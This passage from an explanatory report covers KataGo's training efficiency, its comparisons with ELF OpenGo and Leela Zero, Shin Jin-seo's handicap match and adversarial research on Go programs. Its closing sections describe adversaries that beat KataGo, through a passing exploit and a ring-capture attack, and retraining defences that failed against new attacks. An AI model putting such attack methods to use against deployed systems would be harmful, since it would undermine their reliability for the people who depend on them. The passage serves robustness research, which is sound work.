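| 6 × 96 | 0.75 | 0.4 million | strong or top amateur | 1/24 |
| 10 × 128 | 1.75 | 1.0 million | strong professional | 1/8 |
| 15 × 192 | 7.5 | 2.5 million | superhuman | 1/2.4 |
| 20 × 256 | 19 | 4.2 million | superhuman | 1 |

The strength estimates come from games against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo networks at 1,600 playouts per move, not from games against people. By the rule for estimating computation, playing all 4.2 million games with the largest network would have taken roughly 1.6 times as much. The ablations do not measure how much computation was saved by starting with smaller networks, because all the runs used growing networks.

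Self-play took most of the hardware, as in the earlier projects. It used 16 V100 GPUs for the first two days and 24 after that. Two more GPUs played test games between networks, one trained the current network, and one trained the next larger network when needed, bringing the maximum to 28 GPUs. The run recorded 241 million positions, about 57 per game, and training used each one about four times on average, compared with about once in ELF OpenGo.

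KataGo kept AlphaGo Zero's test for new networks but made it much easier to pass. A candidate had to win at least 100 of 200 games played with short searches, whereas DeepMind had required it to win more than 55% of 400. A network of equal strength would pass slightly more than half the time, so the test mainly kept out networks that had become clearly worse. Each candidate was an average of several recent sets of weights, which smooths out random changes during training.

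KataGo had to play its games to the end, because a resigned game has no final ownership or score. To save computation, it shortened its searches once one side's estimated chance of winning had been below 5% for five turns in a row, and it recorded as few as a tenth of the positions after that. Wu found that this took only slightly more computation than resigning. Playing to the end also avoided the false results that early resignations had caused in Facebook's run.

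At first 37.5% of the games were on the full board, and this share rose to half after two days. The rest were on boards from 9 by 9 to 18 by 18. According to the notes on KataGo's methods, training on mixed sizes seemed at least as fast up to professional strength as training on the full board alone, perhaps because small boards give quicker feedback.

Debugging and tuning probably mattered about as much as some of the named techniques. According to KataGo's project history, an earlier run in February 2019 lasted seven days on up to 35 GPUs, and the second run passed its strength after three and a half days on at most 28. At those maximum GPU counts, the computation needed fell from 245 GPU-days to 98, a factor of 2.5, which is larger than any single factor in the ablations. Jane Street credited major bug fixes and minor optimizations, while the project history mentions much better settings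 and further improvements. How much each contributed is unclear.

### Combining the speed-ups

The table lists all six ablations and each run's rating after it had used the equivalent of 2.5 billion evaluations by a 20-block network.

| Component removed | Elo points lost | Factor | Specific to Go? | Where the idea came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playout cap randomization | 87 | 1.37 | no | new in KataGo |
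| Forced playouts and policy target pruning | 53 | 1.25 | no | new in KataGo |
| Global pooling | 176 | 1.60 | no | GoNN; similar methods in image recognition |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 74 | 1.30 | no | DarkForest |
| Predicting ownership and score | 190 | 1.65 | yes | CGI, the Taiwanese program; GoNN |
| Go-specific inputs and endgame shortcuts | 161 | 1.55 | yes | inputs similar to those of earlier Go networks |

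Multiplying the factors gives

$$1.37 \times 1.25 \times 1.60 \times 1.30 \times 1.65 \times 1.55 \approx 9.1$$

This would be the combined speed-up if each technique helped by the same factor with or without the others. Wu did not train a version with none of the six, so nobody has checked this directly, and there are reasons to doubt it.

The product of the ablation factors can be too low when two techniques solve the same problem. If either one alone would double the speed of training, removing one does not slow training, because the other still solves the problem. Each ablation then gives a factor of 1, so the product is 1, although the two techniques together give a factor of 2. The product can also be too high. If two techniques double the speed only when used together, removing either one loses the whole gain. Each ablation then gives a factor of 2, so the product is 4, although the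 true factor is still 2.

Some of KataGo's techniques may overlap, and others may depend on each other. Randomized searches and ownership targets both make up for the shortage of game results, so removing only one may understate its value. Forced playouts depend on pruning, because without it the network would learn from more bad moves. Wu removed forced playouts and pruning together, which avoided counting their shared gain twice.

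Wu had another reason to suspect that 9.1 was too low. The benefits of pooling, forced playouts with pruning, and predicting the reply were small early in the ablation runs and grew towards the end. The runs stopped after about two days, when the main run had just moved to 15 blocks and had 17 days left. If the benefits kept growing, the short runs underestimated them. This is plausible, but the ablations cannot confirm it, and some techniques might have mattered less once the network became very strong. Wu also attributed part of the difference from the earlier projects to their infrastructure and implementation, which the ablations do not cover.

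The individual factors are uncertain too. Apart from the five runs with fixed searches, Wu describes only one run for each ablation, so differences as small as 53 or 74 Elo points could be partly luck. Wu also had limited resources for tuning. He mostly guessed the weights on the extra predictions, aiming to make the new terms noticeable without letting them dominate training. Better weights might have increased the gains.

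The four general techniques together reduce the computation needed by a factor of about 3.6, and the two Go-specific ones by a factor of about 2.6. The division is not sharp, because ownership exists only in games like Go, but predicting the parts of a result is useful much more widely. Other researchers have used several of the general techniques. Braun's chess program uses pooling, growing networks and a prediction of the next search result, although Braun did not measure how much most of them added to its strength. Pooling seemed to speed up learning in chess but made no clear difference to the final strength.

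Most of the measured speed-up came from ideas that already existed in some form. The two techniques new in KataGo, playout cap randomization and forced playouts with pruning, account for a combined factor of 1.7, compared with 5.3 for the other four. Several smaller parts came from other open projects. The growing networks and a rule for valuing moves the search has not yet tried came from Leela Zero, and a small adjustment that keeps the network from settling on one move too early came from SAI.

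DarkForest's prediction of later moves and the Taiwanese team's ownership targets were both public before the AlphaGo Zero paper came out. Facebook used neither in ELF OpenGo, its reproduction of AlphaZero, even though Yuandong Tian worked on both DarkForest and ELF OpenGo. Facebook probably left them out because it wanted to reproduce DeepMind's method, and adding improvements would have made the results harder to compare. Wu was trying to reduce the computation needed for training, and could test many ideas on existing games before running self-play.

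## How large KataGo's saving was

Wu measured KataGo's saving over Facebook's final network in two ways. One adds up processor time, and the other estimates how many positions each program's networks evaluated during self-play. Both give a factor of about 50.

### Processor time

Facebook generated games on 2,000 V100 GPUs, and its final network took 13 to 14 days. KataGo used about 27 V100s for 19 days. In GPU-years (one GPU running for a year), that is

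$$\frac{2{,}000 \times 13.5}{365} \approx 74 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{27 \times 19}{365} \approx 1.4$$

ELF OpenGo used 53 times as much GPU time as KataGo, counting 13 to 14 days of ELF OpenGo's training. Facebook's whole run lasted 16 days, or 88 GPU-years, but the shorter period is the fairer figure because Facebook chose its final network from step 1.29 million of 1.5 million.

Both projects used the same GPU model, so their totals can be compared directly. The comparison slightly understates KataGo's saving, because KataGo's total includes the GPUs for training and test games, while Facebook's covers only self-play. KataGo's self-play used 16 GPUs for two days and 24 for the other 17 days, or 1.2 GPU-years. Facebook's self-play used about 61 times as much.

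Wu also gave a total of 41 TPU-years for AlphaZero, about 29 times KataGo's 1.4 V100-years. That ratio is a poor measure of KataGo's saving, because a TPU and a V100 do different amounts of work in a year and nobody has published a reliable conversion for this kind of network. KataGo never played AlphaZero, because DeepMind did not release the weights, so nobody knows whether the two reached the same strength.

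The total of 41 TPU-years is also uncertain. With 5,000 TPUs, it equals three days of self-play, which matches neither of the durations DeepMind reported for the Go run. The preprint's 34 hours come to 19 TPU-years, and the journal version's 13 days come to 178. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (Tsai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts AlphaZero's self-play at roughly 1.5 million TPU-hours, or 171 TPU-years, which is close to the journal version's figure.

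### Counting evaluations

Processor time also depends on how well each team programmed its GPUs. Wu's second measure was meant to remove most of that. It counts the positions that the networks evaluated in self-play, which Wu calls queries, and weights each query by the rule used earlier to compare Leela Zero's networks. For a network with $b$ blocks and $c$ channels,

$$\text{cost per query} \propto b\,c^2$$

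Doubling the blocks doubles the number of layers. Doubling the channels quadruples the work in each layer, because every output channel depends on every input channel. KataGo's first network had 6 blocks and 96 channels, and its last had 20 and 256:

$$\frac{20 \times 256^2}{6 \times 96^2} = \frac{1{,}310{,}720}{55{,}296} \approx 24$$

By this rule, the first network could evaluate about 24 positions for the cost of one evaluation by the last.

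Wu could count KataGo's queries directly but had to estimate Facebook's. Wu sampled the average game length from the games Facebook had released, multiplied it by 1,600 playouts per move, and took off 20%. The discount is there because a search often reaches the same position through a different order of moves and can reuse the stored evaluation. Facebook had played about 17 million games by the time it saved its final network. At 150 moves per game, the method gives

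$$17{,}000{,}000 \times 150 \times 1{,}600 \times 0.8 \approx 3.3 \text{ trillion queries}$$

Wu found that KataGo reached the same strength for about a fiftieth of Facebook's cost on this measure.

The measure leaves out the computation used for training and test games, and it makes small networks look more efficient than they are, because GPUs run them inefficiently. Wu also overstated KataGo's computation by counting every query as if it were on a full board, although at least half of KataGo's games were on smaller ones. A query on a 9-by-9 board, which has 81 points instead of 361, takes less than a quarter of the work.

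KataGo reduced processor time and queries by similar factors, so most of the gain probably came from learning more from each query. If the gain had come mainly from keeping its GPUs busier, processor time would have fallen far more than queries.

### The matches with ELF OpenGo

The comparison is also valid only if KataGo was as strong as ELF OpenGo. Wu ran three 400-game matches between them on a single V100.

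| Search per move | KataGo's wins in 400 games | Elo lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 playouts each | 239 | 69 ± 36 |
| 9 seconds for KataGo, 16,000 playouts for ELF OpenGo | 246 | 81 ± 36 |
| 7.5 seconds each, with larger batches for ELF OpenGo | 254 | 96 ± 37 |

The margins are two standard deviations, so chance is unlikely to explain any of the three results. In the second match, ELF OpenGo needed about nine seconds for its 16,000 playouts, which made the thinking times equal. In the third, Wu sped up ELF OpenGo by doubling the number of positions it evaluated at once, and cut KataGo's time to match. KataGo was therefore ahead with equal playouts and with equal time, and at two quite different depths of search. Wu did not test the 80,000 playouts per move that Facebook had used against professionals.

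Wu also rated the programs in a pool of about 21,000 games with many Leela Zero networks. All of them searched 1,600 visits per move and chose their first 20 moves with a little randomness, so the games would differ. Wu matched networks of similar strength more often, to avoid playing many games whose result was nearly certain. The frequency of a pairing was proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is one side's probability of winning, so an even pairing came up about five times as often as one with a 95% favourite.

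In this pool, ELF OpenGo was at about zero and KataGo finished at +76, which agrees with the direct matches. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* more cautiously described the final network as around the full strength of ELF OpenGo.

KataGo's best 15-block network, which it used until day 7.5, was still 329 points behind. The last 400 points took the remaining 11.5 days, with networks that needed more compute. A comparison at a lower strength could therefore have given a very different factor, as the results against Leela Zero show.

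### The comparison with Leela Zero

By the query measure, KataGo learned about ten times as efficiently as Leela Zero. This estimate is much less secure than the one for ELF OpenGo, because some of Leela Zero's training data was no longer online and Wu had to fill the gaps by interpolation. It also has several biases, most of which make KataGo's advantage look too small:

- Wu compared strength at equal visits, and each visit by Leela Zero's last networks cost twice as much as one of KataGo's.
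- Wu did not count the cost of the games that Leela Zero borrowed from Facebook's networks.
- Leela Zero trained for more than two years. New networks had time to reach the volunteers before many more games were played, whereas KataGo had to learn quickly from many machines at once.

The main bias in the other direction comes from Leela Zero's early bugs. Even if they had wasted 15% of its computation, excluding that 15% would only reduce the factor from 10 to 8.5.

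The first version of Wu's paper, from February 2019, claimed less for KataGo, based on an earlier seven-day run that ended just below the strength of Leela Zero's 130th network. Wu estimated that KataGo had needed about a fifth as much self-play computation as Leela Zero to get there, but between a thirtieth and a hundredth as much to reach moderate to strong amateur level. The advantage had shrunk as the programs improved, and Wu warned that some techniques might need changing or phasing out in longer runs.

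The second run removed most of this worry. It passed the first run's strength with about 2.5 times less GPU time, which would raise a fivefold advantage to about twelvefold. That is consistent with the later tenfold estimate, even though that comparison extends to much stronger networks.

### What the totals leave out

The 1.4 GPU-years cover one successful run. The February run used up to 0.67 GPU-years, and what Wu learned from it improved the second run. Including the February run brings KataGo's total to about 2.1 GPU-years and cuts the ratio from 53 to 36.

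But Facebook also had an earlier run, a prototype that trained on 2,000 GPUs for about two weeks, or about 77 GPU-years. With both projects' earlier runs included, the totals are about 151 and 2.1 GPU-years, and the ratio rises to about 73. Wu's ten ablation runs, of two days each, would add about 1.1 GPU-years to KataGo's total if they used as many GPUs as the main run did at first. The ratio would still be 47, so trial runs do not account for the saving, though both teams also ran smaller tests that nobody has added up.

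The saving from earlier projects' lessons is harder to measure. By 2019 Wu could read DeepMind's papers and pseudocode, Facebook's list of settings that worked, and Leela Zero's code and discussions. Wu also credited MiniGo, another open reimplementation, with establishing basic technical details that were not obvious from DeepMind's papers. Facebook had to find the search constant through trial runs on its own hardware, whereas Wu could start from a published value. Without these sources, KataGo would probably have had more failed runs, but nobody can say how many.

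The totals also leave out people's time. Facebook's team had seven members, while KataGo had one main developer, who had already spent time on the GoNN experiments. Neither project published its working hours, so the fiftyfold figure covers only the saving in computation.

### The gap between nine and fifty

The gains measured in Wu's six ablations multiply to 9.1. KataGo's saving over Facebook was about 50-fold, which leaves a factor of about 5.5 unexplained. Its saving over Leela Zero was about 10-fold, which leaves a factor of only 1.1. This close match is partly luck, given the biases in the Leela Zero estimate, but it suggests that much of the unexplained saving over Facebook comes from things that Leela Zero and KataGo did and Facebook did not.

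One of these is starting with small networks, which reduced the computation KataGo needed by a factor of about 1.6. Facebook also trained for about 1.7 times as long as it needed to, if 750,000 steps would have been enough, as Tian and colleagues thought. Together these account for a factor of about 2.8, leaving a factor of about 2 unaccounted for.

Facebook's scale may explain some of the remaining difference. With 2,000 GPUs playing slow games, many games came partly from networks that were out of date. A smaller group of machines playing for longer avoids much of this problem. The query measure does not correct for it, because a query by an outdated network counts the same but yields less useful training data. A precise test would have required rebuilding a system of thousands of processors, which was beyond Wu's resources.

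Better settings could explain the rest. Wu's two runs in 2019 differed by a factor of 2.5, and much of that came from tuning and bug fixes. These factors are rough and overlap, so they show only that the remaining factor of 5.5 has plausible causes, not how much each contributed.

KataGo also used some of its computation to learn abilities that the comparison did not measure. It learned to play on several board sizes, under different rules and with unusual values of komi, mainly so that people could use it to analyse their own games. In the first version of the paper, Wu reported that training on several board sizes sped up early learning slightly but seemed to reduce strength on the full board later. A program trained only for standard games might have saved a little more computation.

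Wu attributes the size of the saving to easy improvements that DeepMind had not made. In Go Magic's edited interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, he said that DeepMind had deliberately kept its system as plain as possible to show that the basic method worked without extra optimisation. He said that after AlphaZero, many new ideas worked on the first try, although most would normally fail. He was sure that DeepMind's researchers knew many of these improvements were possible. His account is an outsider's guess, but it fits the ablations, in which several moderate improvements add up and no single one dominates.

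### Later runs

KataGo's third official run lasted from December 2019 to June 2020 and included 157 days of actual training, according to the project's history. It started with 28 GPUs and grew to 36 after two weeks and 46 after 38 days. The table gives the processor time for each run, assuming that all GPU-years are comparable.

| Run | GPUs | Days | GPU-years | Strength reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
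| Facebook's final network | 2,000 | 13–14 | 74 | reference |
| KataGo, February 2019 | up to 35 | 7 | up to 0.67 | just below Leela Zero's 130th network |
| KataGo, May–June 2019 | about 27 | 19 | 1.4 | slightly above Facebook's |
| KataGo, 2020 run, first two weeks | 28 | 12–14 | 0.9–1.1 | passed the June 2019 network |
| KataGo, 2020 run, complete | 28–46 | 157 | 18 | far above the June 2019 network |

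When the third run passed the June 2019 network, it had therefore used about 70 to 80 times less processor time than Facebook's run. KataGo's developers estimated that the new run learned 1.5 to 2 times as efficiently as the June 2019 run. The whole 2020 run used a quarter of the processor time that went into Facebook's final network.

In the developers' rating pool, the last 20-block network of 2020 was 737 Elo points above the 20-block network of June 2019. The best 40-block network was about 1,000 points above it at equal visits, but each visit takes the larger network twice as long. The opponents were mostly networks from the same run, so these differences may not fully hold against other programs. The developers guessed that Leela Zero's 272nd network would have scored between 1,250 and 1,450 in this pool. KataGo reached that range between roughly day 35 and day 65, after three to seven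 GPU-years.

These comparisons also depend on when each run lowers its learning rate, which sets the size of each correction to the weights. In 2020 the 40-block network gained 229 points in the last twelve days, mostly because the developers had cut the learning rate. They had kept it higher until then because a network with a low learning rate soon stops improving. Two networks with the same history can therefore differ by 200 points or more if only one has had its final learning-rate cut.

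Since 28 November 2020, volunteers have continued the training from the end of the third run. By July 2026, 1,413 people had contributed 95 million games, according to KataGo's training site. That is about 23 times as many as in the 19-day run. Only 30 people had sent games in the most recent week. The site does not record total processor time, and the volunteers' machines vary widely, so this training can't be compared with the earlier runs in GPU-years.

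### New networks and search

The volunteer run moved to 60-block networks in January 2022. A year later, KataGo's *New Neural Net Architecture!* introduced the nested bottleneck, a block design that reduces the number of channels before the most computationally intensive convolutions and increases it again afterwards. The first network with this design had 18 of these larger blocks and was about as strong as the 60-block networks. On many machines its speed was between those of the 40-block and 60-block networks, and on some it was at least as fast as a 40-block network. The new design also trained faster, though the release notes don't include a figure. The rule of blocks times channels squared doesn't fairly compare the new networks with the earlier ones, because it assumes that every block has the older structure.

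The volunteer run received its first network of this type in March 2023 and a larger one, with 28 blocks, in May 2024. The developers expected the larger network to be stronger even at equal thinking time.

Other gains required no new training. One set of search improvements added about 75 Elo points, perhaps half of which would also apply to older networks. A later version searched a graph instead of a tree, so it examined a position only once even if several sequences of moves led to it. This added between zero and nearly 100 points, depending on the hardware and thinking time. The training site estimates that doubling the speed is worth 150 to 250 points, so a gain of 75 points is like running about 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast.

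Small networks have improved as well. KataGo's *Extra Networks* lists a 6-block, 64-channel network, posted in April 2025, that may match or beat many of the old 10-block networks at equal visits. By Wu's rule, it needs about a seventh of the computation per position. A contributor optimised it heavily for the full board, and it may be weak on other sizes or in fights that stretch across the board. The network saves computation during play, but the amount used to train it is not public.

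In 2026 the changes extended to the training method and the basic design of the network. The release described in KataGo's *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (25 May 2026) added Muon, a different rule for adjusting the weights, which the developers said "trains a lot faster" than the earlier ones. A contributor had already used a new rule of this kind to train a strong network, released in March, mostly on the volunteers' public games. Anyone who trains on those games can skip most of the self-play, which took by far the most computation in every earlier run.

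The May release could also train transformers, the type of network behind large language models, but the playing program could not run them until that summer. In a transformer layer, unlike a convolutional one, every point on the board can draw on information from every other point. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, a notice from a site that reviews users' games, reported significantly stronger analysis at essentially the same speed and with the same number of playouts. It gave no Elo figures, and the site sells this analysis, so the notice is weak evidence about the size of the gain.

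### Recent research on cheaper self-play

Tsai and colleagues tried to save computation by choosing better starting positions. AlphaZero begins every self-play game from an empty board, so it keeps replaying positions it already understands. Their program looks for positions it has misjudged and starts new games from them. For a position at move $t$ of a game that ends at move $T$ with result $z$, they measure the misjudgement, or regret, as

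$$R(s_t) = \frac{1}{T-t} \sum_{i=t}^{T} \left( V(s_i) - z \right)^2$$

where $V(s_i)$ is the search's value for the move it chose. If the program thought it was winning with a value of 0.8 and then lost, that position adds $(0.8 + 1)^2 = 3.24$ to the sum. If it had already expected to lose, with a value of −0.9, the position adds only 0.01. The program keeps a store of high-regret positions and returns to them until its estimates improve. An extra output of the network also picks out promising positions that the search considered but the game never reached.

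Across 9-by-9 Go and two other board games, the method gained an average of 77 Elo points over ordinary AlphaZero training. In a second experiment, continued training with the method raised the win rate against KataGo of a 9-by-9 Go program that had nearly stopped improving from 69.3% to 78.2%, a gain of about 80 Elo points. Continued ordinary training brought no improvement. Nobody has shown that these gains carry over to the full-size board. KataGo might also benefit less than a plain AlphaZero program, because it already starts some games from altered or unusual positions.

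Building a strong Go program has also become cheaper. Eric Jang, a former Google robotics researcher who had rebuilt AlphaGo, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that it takes a few thousand dollars of rented computing, and he credited KataGo with a fortyfold reduction. Faster processors and programming help from language models also lowered the price, so it does not isolate the improvement in training methods.

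## How strong the followers were

No follower played AlphaGo, because DeepMind released neither the code nor the weights. The followers can be compared with AlphaGo only indirectly, through human opponents they had in common, the games DeepMind published, or chains of ratings.

### Comparing programs that never met

Once a program wins every game against humans, its record gives only a lower limit on its strength. By the reasoning applied earlier to ELF OpenGo's 20–0 record, AlphaGo Master's 60 straight online wins are strong evidence of a win rate above 95%, or a lead of at least 516 Elo points over the professionals it played. The same calculation gave 317 points for ELF OpenGo, but the two limits differ only because Master played three times as many games. AlphaGo Lee's 4–1 score against Lee Sedol comes from so few games that it fits a true win rate anywhere from 28% to 99%.

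Professionals have studied with strong programs since about 2017, so a program probably has to be stronger to achieve a given score against the best player of 2026 than against the best player of 2016.

Another approach is to analyse AlphaGo's published games with a later program and add up how many points each move lost. The result depends on what the later program is designed to maximise. AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning and often gave up points when it was ahead, which spectators in 2016 mistook for careless play. KataGo's search also gives some weight to the final margin, so it would count some harmless moves as mistakes. It would also miss any mistake that it would have made itself. The published games may not be representative either, because DeepMind chose which ones to release.

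*Analysing KataGo* (2024) avoided these faults by comparing KataGo with a solver that plays certain endgames perfectly. The solver treats the position as separate local contests, works out the exact value of each, and looks for the move that improves the position most. If it cannot rank several candidates that way, it searches them all. This measures how far KataGo is from perfect play, but only in endgames that divide into separate contests.

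The best evidence of the followers' strength is how they built their programs. ELF OpenGo's final network was the same size as the smaller AlphaGo Zero network and learned by nearly the same method, from about 20 million games instead of 4.9 million. That AlphaGo Zero network beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated Lee Sedol, 100–0, which implies a lead of at least 600 Elo points. ELF OpenGo could therefore have lost 600 points to bugs and badly chosen settings and still matched AlphaGo Lee, given a similar amount of search, so it was very likely the stronger program. It is much less clear whether ELF OpenGo also matched AlphaGo Zero, because a loss of 100 or 200 points could easily have gone unnoticed.

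KataGo's network of June 2019 was slightly stronger than ELF OpenGo, and its 2020 networks were much stronger still, so KataGo has probably passed every version of AlphaGo. A poster in *Anyone else looking forward to this?*, a thread on the Online Go Server forum, wrote that the best programs were at least two handicap stones stronger than AlphaGo, even on consumer hardware. The poster gave no evidence and did not say which version of AlphaGo they meant. Another poster wrote, also without a source, that analyses in May 2024 already showed KataGo's first 28-block network to be stronger than Fine Art.

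### Why self-play ratings inflate

AlphaGo Zero's rating of 5,185 and Leela Zero's of 13,400 cannot be compared directly, because the two scales have no common opponent and Leela Zero's is inflated for at least two reasons. If the ratings were on the same scale, AlphaGo Zero would win fewer than one in $10^{20}$ games against Leela Zero.

One source of inflation is selection. Suppose a project uses DeepMind's 55% test and adds each accepted network's measured lead to the rating. A network only as strong as the current one passes by luck about one time in fifty, and each lucky pass adds at least 35 points. With 700 candidates, as in DeepMind's three-day run, about 14 would pass even if training had achieved nothing, raising the rating by about 490 points. Real improvements are overstated too, because a network is more likely to pass when luck has raised its score.

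A network can also get better at beating its predecessor without improving as much at Go overall. Suppose C beats B in 60% of games and B beats A in 60%. Each result implies a gap of about 70 Elo points, which puts C 141 points above A and implies that C will win 69% of their games. If C beat B partly by exploiting habits particular to B, C might win only 60% or less against A, and the error grows with each network added to the chain. Successive networks in a self-play run share most of their training data, and so many of the same habits and blind spots, which means a small difference between them can decide a lot of games.

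Playing every network against many others, including much older ones, reduces both problems but doesn't remove them, because all the networks may still come from one family, as most of those in KataGo's rating pool do.

### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul. Shin was one of the four professionals who lost to ELF OpenGo in 2018. Against KataGo he took two handicap stones, and he lost the first game and won the next two.

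| Game | Date | Moves | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 July | 245 | Shin resigned |
| 2 | 19 July | 290 | Shin won by 4.5 points |
| 3 | 21 July | 221 | Shin won by 11.5 points |

The conditions favoured Shin. He had five hours per game and then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds, according to *韩国棋手申真谞再战围棋AI KataGo，受让两子扳平比分* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家 that cites the Yonhap news agency. KataGo ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards, a consumer model from 2020. It also had to stop computing while Shin was thinking, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026).

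The rule against thinking during Shin's turns probably mattered. The second game took about 4 hours 50 minutes. KataGo's 145 moves took at most 48 minutes of that, so Shin spent about 100 seconds on each of his. If KataGo had been allowed to think during his turns, it would have had up to six times as long per move. Some of that search would have gone into replies Shin did not play, but it could still have been worth a few hundred Elo points.

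The Go teacher Nate Morse said the komi was half a point in an interview with the game designer Lantz in *go lives*, a month after the match. The Chinese reports put Shin's starting lead at about 17 to 18.5 points, which is consistent with that komi. Ke Jie had given full komi in his two-stone game against Fine Art in January 2018, so Shin's handicap was about seven points larger.

The organisers do not seem to have said which KataGo network they used. This is a serious gap, because the networks differ by hundreds of Elo points. It is also unclear how KataGo was set up for handicap play. It has an optional handicap mode, learned from training games in which one side searched more than the other. In this mode it plays more aggressively, on the assumption that a weaker opponent will not find the refutation. Morse said the organisers had turned this down for the match, but he also found KataGo's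 third move in the first game, an oddly distant approach to a corner, very hard to explain without it.

Shin told interviewers that this move had unsettled him. He played too defensively, then too aggressively to make up for it. KataGo's estimate of his chance of winning started at 99%, began to fall after move 70, and was below 50% by move 102.

In the second game Shin chose the flying knife, a complicated corner sequence that he had memorised. It ran to move 53 and filled nearly a quarter of the board, which left KataGo less room to create trouble. KataGo has no memorised sequences and has to work each one out. Morse thought KataGo had predicted that a human would go wrong in the complications. Shin's estimated chance of winning stayed at 99% until move 160, when he cut off a white group in the centre. The cut gained points but complicated the position, and the estimate slipped to 98%.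 It later fell as low as 89% as KataGo counterattacked, before Shin found a way to win.

In the third game, Shin took territory and avoided fights (서울신문, *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승*, 2026). He won by 11.5 points (서울신문, 2026; 강, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, 2026), and the margin surprised Morse far more than the win did. Morse estimates that Fine Art still wins about 90% of its fast two-stone games against professionals and usually loses the others by only a point or two.

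### What two stones imply

The result does not show that Shin could beat KataGo in an even game. He started the third game about 18.5 points ahead and finished 11.5 ahead, so KataGo gained 7 points on him. It gained 14 in the second game and more than 18 in the first. In an even game with normal komi, he would have started roughly level, so the same play would have lost his best game by about 7 points. Shin also gave up points on purpose to keep the position simple. In an even game he would have had no lead to give up, and he could not have avoided fights once he was behind.

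Three games are also too few to measure the gap, since two wins in three fit a true win rate anywhere from 9% to 99% at this handicap. They show at most that two stones made for a competitive match when the human had plenty of time and the program had little. The gap looks larger at shorter time limits. xela (2026), in *Code Name*, tallied seven games from an event in April 2026 in which professionals had five minutes each plus three 30-second periods. The professionals lost on time with three stones, won with four, won one of three games with five, and won both games with six. This is weak evidence because the organisers named neither the players nor the program in the material xela found, but misreadings under time pressure would explain the difference from Seoul.

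Two stones is a smaller handicap than DeepMind's figures might suggest for a program that has trained for years beyond AlphaGo's level. DeepMind put Master three stones above AlphaGo Lee, which had beaten Lee Sedol. If these gaps added up, Master could have given Lee more than three stones, and KataGo, which is probably stronger still, should have beaten Shin easily. The discrepancy is probably partly because Shin is stronger than Lee was and had more time. Handicap games between related programs may also exaggerate differences, for the same reasons that self-play ratings do.

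The gap in stones is also limited, so KataGo can be far ahead of Shin in Elo but only about two stones ahead on the board. Morse guessed that KataGo is within one stone, or about 14 points, of perfect play. If he is right, even a perfect program could give Shin only about three stones under these conditions, although it might win every even game against KataGo. A program that beat KataGo by half a point in nine games out of ten would be 380 Elo points stronger but barely better in points on the board.

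### Opponents trained to beat KataGo

Shin had to play excellent Go to win with a two-stone start. Other opponents have beaten KataGo in even games while playing badly.

In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues began training programs solely to beat KataGo, and they published the results the following year in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. Their method resembles the AlphaGo Zero recipe, except that the attacking program, or adversary, plays against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself and learns only from its own side of the games. When the adversary's search reaches a position where KataGo is to move, it uses KataGo's network to predict the reply. Training starts against early, weak versions of KataGo and moves on to stronger ones with more search.

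The first adversary exploited the rules by passing after KataGo passed, which ended the game. KataGo passed because it evaluated the game as won. But under the rules it had trained with, the adversary's hopeless stones still counted if they were uncaptured, so the area around them did not count as KataGo's territory. Many Go players dismissed this as a technicality. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing too early, which defeated the attack completely. They then trained a second adversary.

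The second adversary won by capturing stones. It lets KataGo form a ring of stones around a small living group, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. This adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million playouts per move, over a hundred times what ELF OpenGo used against professionals. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

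Amateurs can beat the adversary because it is poor at ordinary Go, but they can also copy its strategy. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, studied its games and then beat a KataGo program in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

The ring attack also sometimes works against programs other than KataGo. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and, as mentioned earlier, 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but an ordinary program as weak as the adversary would win almost no games. An adversary trained directly against either program would probably do much better. DeepMind's programs used the same basic method, so they may well have had the same weakness, but nobody outside DeepMind could test for it without the weights.

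### Attempts to fix the weakness

KataGo's developers responded by adding ring positions to its training. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues, a group that overlaps with the first, tested this defence and two others by training a new adversary against each strengthened program.

| Defence | How it works | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extra positions | KataGo's developers trained it on examples of the attack | 91% |
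| Repeated rounds | The researchers alternately trained an attacker and a defender, nine times | 81% |
| Different network | A transformer replaced the usual convolutional network | 78% |

The defences gave some protection against attacks the programs had already met, but not against new ones. Most of the new attacks were again variations on the ring, so the programs had learned to handle particular examples without learning the general rule. A transformer had much the same weakness, even though it does not have to pass information from point to point along the ring. This is evidence against the idea that convolutional networks misjudge rings because they count information twice when it travels all the way round. KataGo's recent move to transformers is therefore unlikely to solve the problem by itself.

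Training on such positions has continued since then. Morse told Lantz that the famous trick no longer works and that the most obvious attacks are "sort of patched", though he believed many others exist. He also said Shin had not used any of them. KataGo's December 2023 network already had the extra training when Tseng's team beat it 91% of the time, so the only way to find out whether the 2026 networks are safer is to train new adversaries against them.

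### Average strength and worst-case reliability

One reply to this research is that it measures something other than strength. Let $w(o)$ be a program's chance of beating opponent $o$, and $q(o)$ how often it meets that opponent. Average strength and worst-case reliability are then

$$\sum_o q(o)\,w(o) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_o w(o)$$

If one opponent in a thousand used the ring attack and won 97% of the time, and KataGo beat everyone else, its average win rate would still be 99.9%. Its worst case would be the 3% win rate against the opponent using the attack, which is the figure that matters in a match for money against someone who knows it.

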